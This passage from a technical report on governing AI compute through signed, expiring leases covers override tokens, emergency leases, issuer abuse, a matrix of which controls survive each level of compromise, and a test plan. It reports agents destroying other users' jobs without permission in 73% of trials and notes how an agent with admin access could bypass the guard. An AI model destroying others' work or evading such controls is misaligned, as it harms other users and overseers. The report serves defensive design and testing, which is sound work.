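An override should also be narrow. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses AI agents that complete a task by destroying another job that uses the same file, process or capacity. Its program sits between the agent and the system and allows such an action only with an override token. Each token names the requester, task, operation and resource, works only once, and expires after a set time.

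LeaseGuard was tested with two small language models on 60 invented conflicts. Without it, agents instructed to preserve other jobs still destroyed one without permission in 73% of cases. With it, none did. The result depends on every action passing through the program. An agent with direct administrative access to the machine could bypass it, so LeaseGuard would not stop an adversary at level 2 or above.

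Each accelerator could hold one sealed emergency lease, valid for an hour, that two approvers can release with offline keys. On a cluster of 4,000 accelerators, this would let work continue through a one-hour outage that would otherwise waste 3,333 accelerator-hours. An attacker who got the leases released would gain at most 4,000 accelerator-hours. This would raise the exposure after a revocation from the ordinary 667 accelerator-hours to 4,667, or seven times as much. The emergency hours should still count against the quota, and each release should automatically open a review.

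### When the issuer is the problem

Every safeguard described so far assumes an honest issuer. A hostile issuer, or an intruder who controlled the issuer, could stop the whole cluster by refusing renewals. Stopping 4,000 accelerators for one day would waste 96,000 accelerator-hours, worth about $290,000 to $380,000 at the A100 price used earlier.

Favouritism would be harder to notice. If the issuer delayed each ten-minute renewal by one minute for a team it disliked, that team would lose 9% of its compute, and the delays would look like network trouble. The issuer could also approve requests from a team it favoured without asking the usual questions.

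*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could use compute to govern AI, but it also gives many of the critics' objections. Companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors. Central control over computing could help governments suppress dissent and entrench inequality. Records of who computes what could leak trade secrets or expose private activity, and permission requirements could slow an industry that grew without them. Criminals or a misaligned AI system might also take control of a remote off switch.

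A common reply is to split the authority among several people. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons, which need several authorized people to open. They also note that anyone with a veto can block useful work. The two-of-three rule for approving allocations limits that power, because one dishonest approver can neither grant nor block an allocation.

The issuer should also be independent of whoever profits from the compute. Sastry and colleagues note that cloud providers have a financial incentive to grant too much access. They would prefer that regulation set the conditions and providers enforce them.

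Published rules make favouritism easier to prove, because customers who know the limit for their tier can tell whether a refusal follows the rule. Petrie and colleagues note that general rules are harder to use against one party than licences that an authority grants case by case. They would like authorities to be able to prove what they have issued. An authority can do this by producing the licence, but it is harder to prove that no licence exists. An issuer could publish fingerprints of all its leases in an append-only log, and devices could reject any lease missing from it. This would expose secret grants but not refusals, so applicants would also need signed receipts for their requests.

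The issuer can also limit what it learns. To issue an ordinary quota, it needs to know the holder, the amount and the devices, but not the model or its data. Re-running sampled jobs reveals much more, so a separate auditor could do this and report only whether the records matched. Sastry and colleagues suggest that future technology might let a regulator receive a single bit showing whether a computation complied.

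Petrie and colleagues would protect chip owners by allowing some uses even after a licence lapses. These might include small clusters with little outside bandwidth, or particular workloads that authorities have signed as safe. This suits a rule against large training runs but not a quota, because if every host could always run alone, all 500 hosts of a 4,000-accelerator cluster could keep working without a lease.

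The remaining safeguards are legal and procedural. Sastry and colleagues recommend judicial review, whistle-blower protection, public reports and reviews of thresholds at least once a year. They would exclude small-scale computing and reserve advance controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. These safeguards make abuse easier to detect and contest, but a government that controls the courts and the approvers could ignore them.

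### What still holds at each level

The matrix is an inference from the earlier sections' combined findings. It assumes that the issuer's key is safe and that different staff run the hosts, network devices and power meters. The accelerator column refers to a secure in-chip meter, which is not yet on sale.

| Level of compromise | Issuer | Host | Accelerator | Network | Measurements | Reconciliation |
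|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User account or AI agent | Holds, and caps the loss at the victim's allocation | Holds | Holds | Holds | Hold, but permitted work looks normal | Hours balance, though the declared purpose may be false |
| 2. Administrator on one host | Holds | Fails on that host | Holds if the meter ignores the host | Switches and separately managed DPUs hold | Outside meters hold, and that host's telemetry fails | Holds, and shows a gap on one host |
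| 3. Scheduler and database | Holds | Fails on most hosts | Holds if the meter ignores the host | Switches and separately managed DPUs hold | Outside meters hold, and telemetry fails | Holds with the issuer's own inventory and an outside log |
| 4. Firmware or DPUs | Holds, and can refuse devices that fail attestation | Fails if the altered firmware controls the host | Fails if the altered firmware runs the meter | Switches hold, and altered DPUs fail | Outside meters hold, and BMC readings may fail | Holds for figures that do not depend on the altered firmware |
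| 5. The organisation itself | Holds only if the issuer is outside the organisation | Fails | Holds unless the owner can attack the chip physically | Only devices that outsiders control hold | Only sensors that outsiders install and seal hold | Misses undisclosed sites |

The matrix also shows which alarms can count as independent. At level 3, an intruder can write both the scheduler's records and the telemetry, so their agreement doesn't rule out tampering. Comparing a power meter with the issuer's ledger remains useful through level 4.

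### A test plan

Google's engineers also advise testing recovery mechanisms before an emergency. Staff who do not run the cluster should carry out these tests, and only the issuer's ledger should identify the planted jobs as tests. The proposed pass marks assume a cluster with ten-minute leases, which devices renew two minutes early, and a two-minute grace period for saving work.

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
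|---|---|---|
| Jobs over quota | Submit 30 jobs, each on 64 accelerators, that outlast their allowance | Each job stops within the grace period, after at most 2.1 extra accelerator-hours |
| Work without a lease | Start 59 jobs directly on hosts, including copies of declared work | Outside measurements flag all 59, and staff isolate each host within 15 minutes |
| Altered log entries | Edit or delete 20 entries after their fingerprints have left the cluster | The next comparison finds all 20 |
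| Invented log entries | Falsify 2% of a test log, then draw 100 random samples of 200 entries | Re-running the work exposes a false entry in at least 95 samples |
| Expired leases | Present old leases, also with the host's clock turned back | The device refuses all of them |
| Replayed or altered leases | Reuse a lease, copy it to another device, change its amount, and try again after a power cut | The device refuses all of them |
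| Missed renewal | Block renewals for one healthy job | The job pauses, and nobody deletes its data or gives away its accelerators too early |
| Brief loss of contact | Disconnect the issuer for one minute | No job stops |
| Long loss of contact | Disconnect the issuer for one hour | Every accelerator stops within 14 minutes, and jobs later resume from their checkpoints |
| Emergency override | Request one with a single approver, then with a used or expired token | The system refuses each request and opens a review |
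| Faulty lease | Send a few hosts a signed lease with blank fields | They reject it and continue under their last valid lease |

Testers can also compare two logs to check whether access ended when a lease expired. *AI-Paging* (2026) describes a system that routes requests to AI services under leases and removes the routing rule when a lease ends. Its prototype can record both the lease and the rule, so testers could see whether a rule remained after its lease ended. A quota system could record its leases and its permissions to run work in the same way.

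The missed-renewal test is based on a failure that Zhu and colleagues found in their program, which let another task destroy a healthy job whose lease had expired after a missed renewal. An earlier version also accepted a forged task identity, which they fixed by checking the requester as well as the task.

In the tests of leases and overrides, a single wrong acceptance is a failure, because signature and expiry checks should be right every time. Detection tests need enough trials to support a statistical claim. If the system catches all 59 planted jobs, the testers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of jobs like them. Showing with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest runs without an alarm, or a day and a half of the example cluster's work. By comparison, Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on 42 harmless actions.

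Testers should repeat the plan after every change to the firmware, the lease format or the rules. According to Google, quoted in Willison (2025), its region-by-region release did not reveal the fault behind the June 2025 outage because the faulty code ran only after a policy change, and nobody made one during the release.
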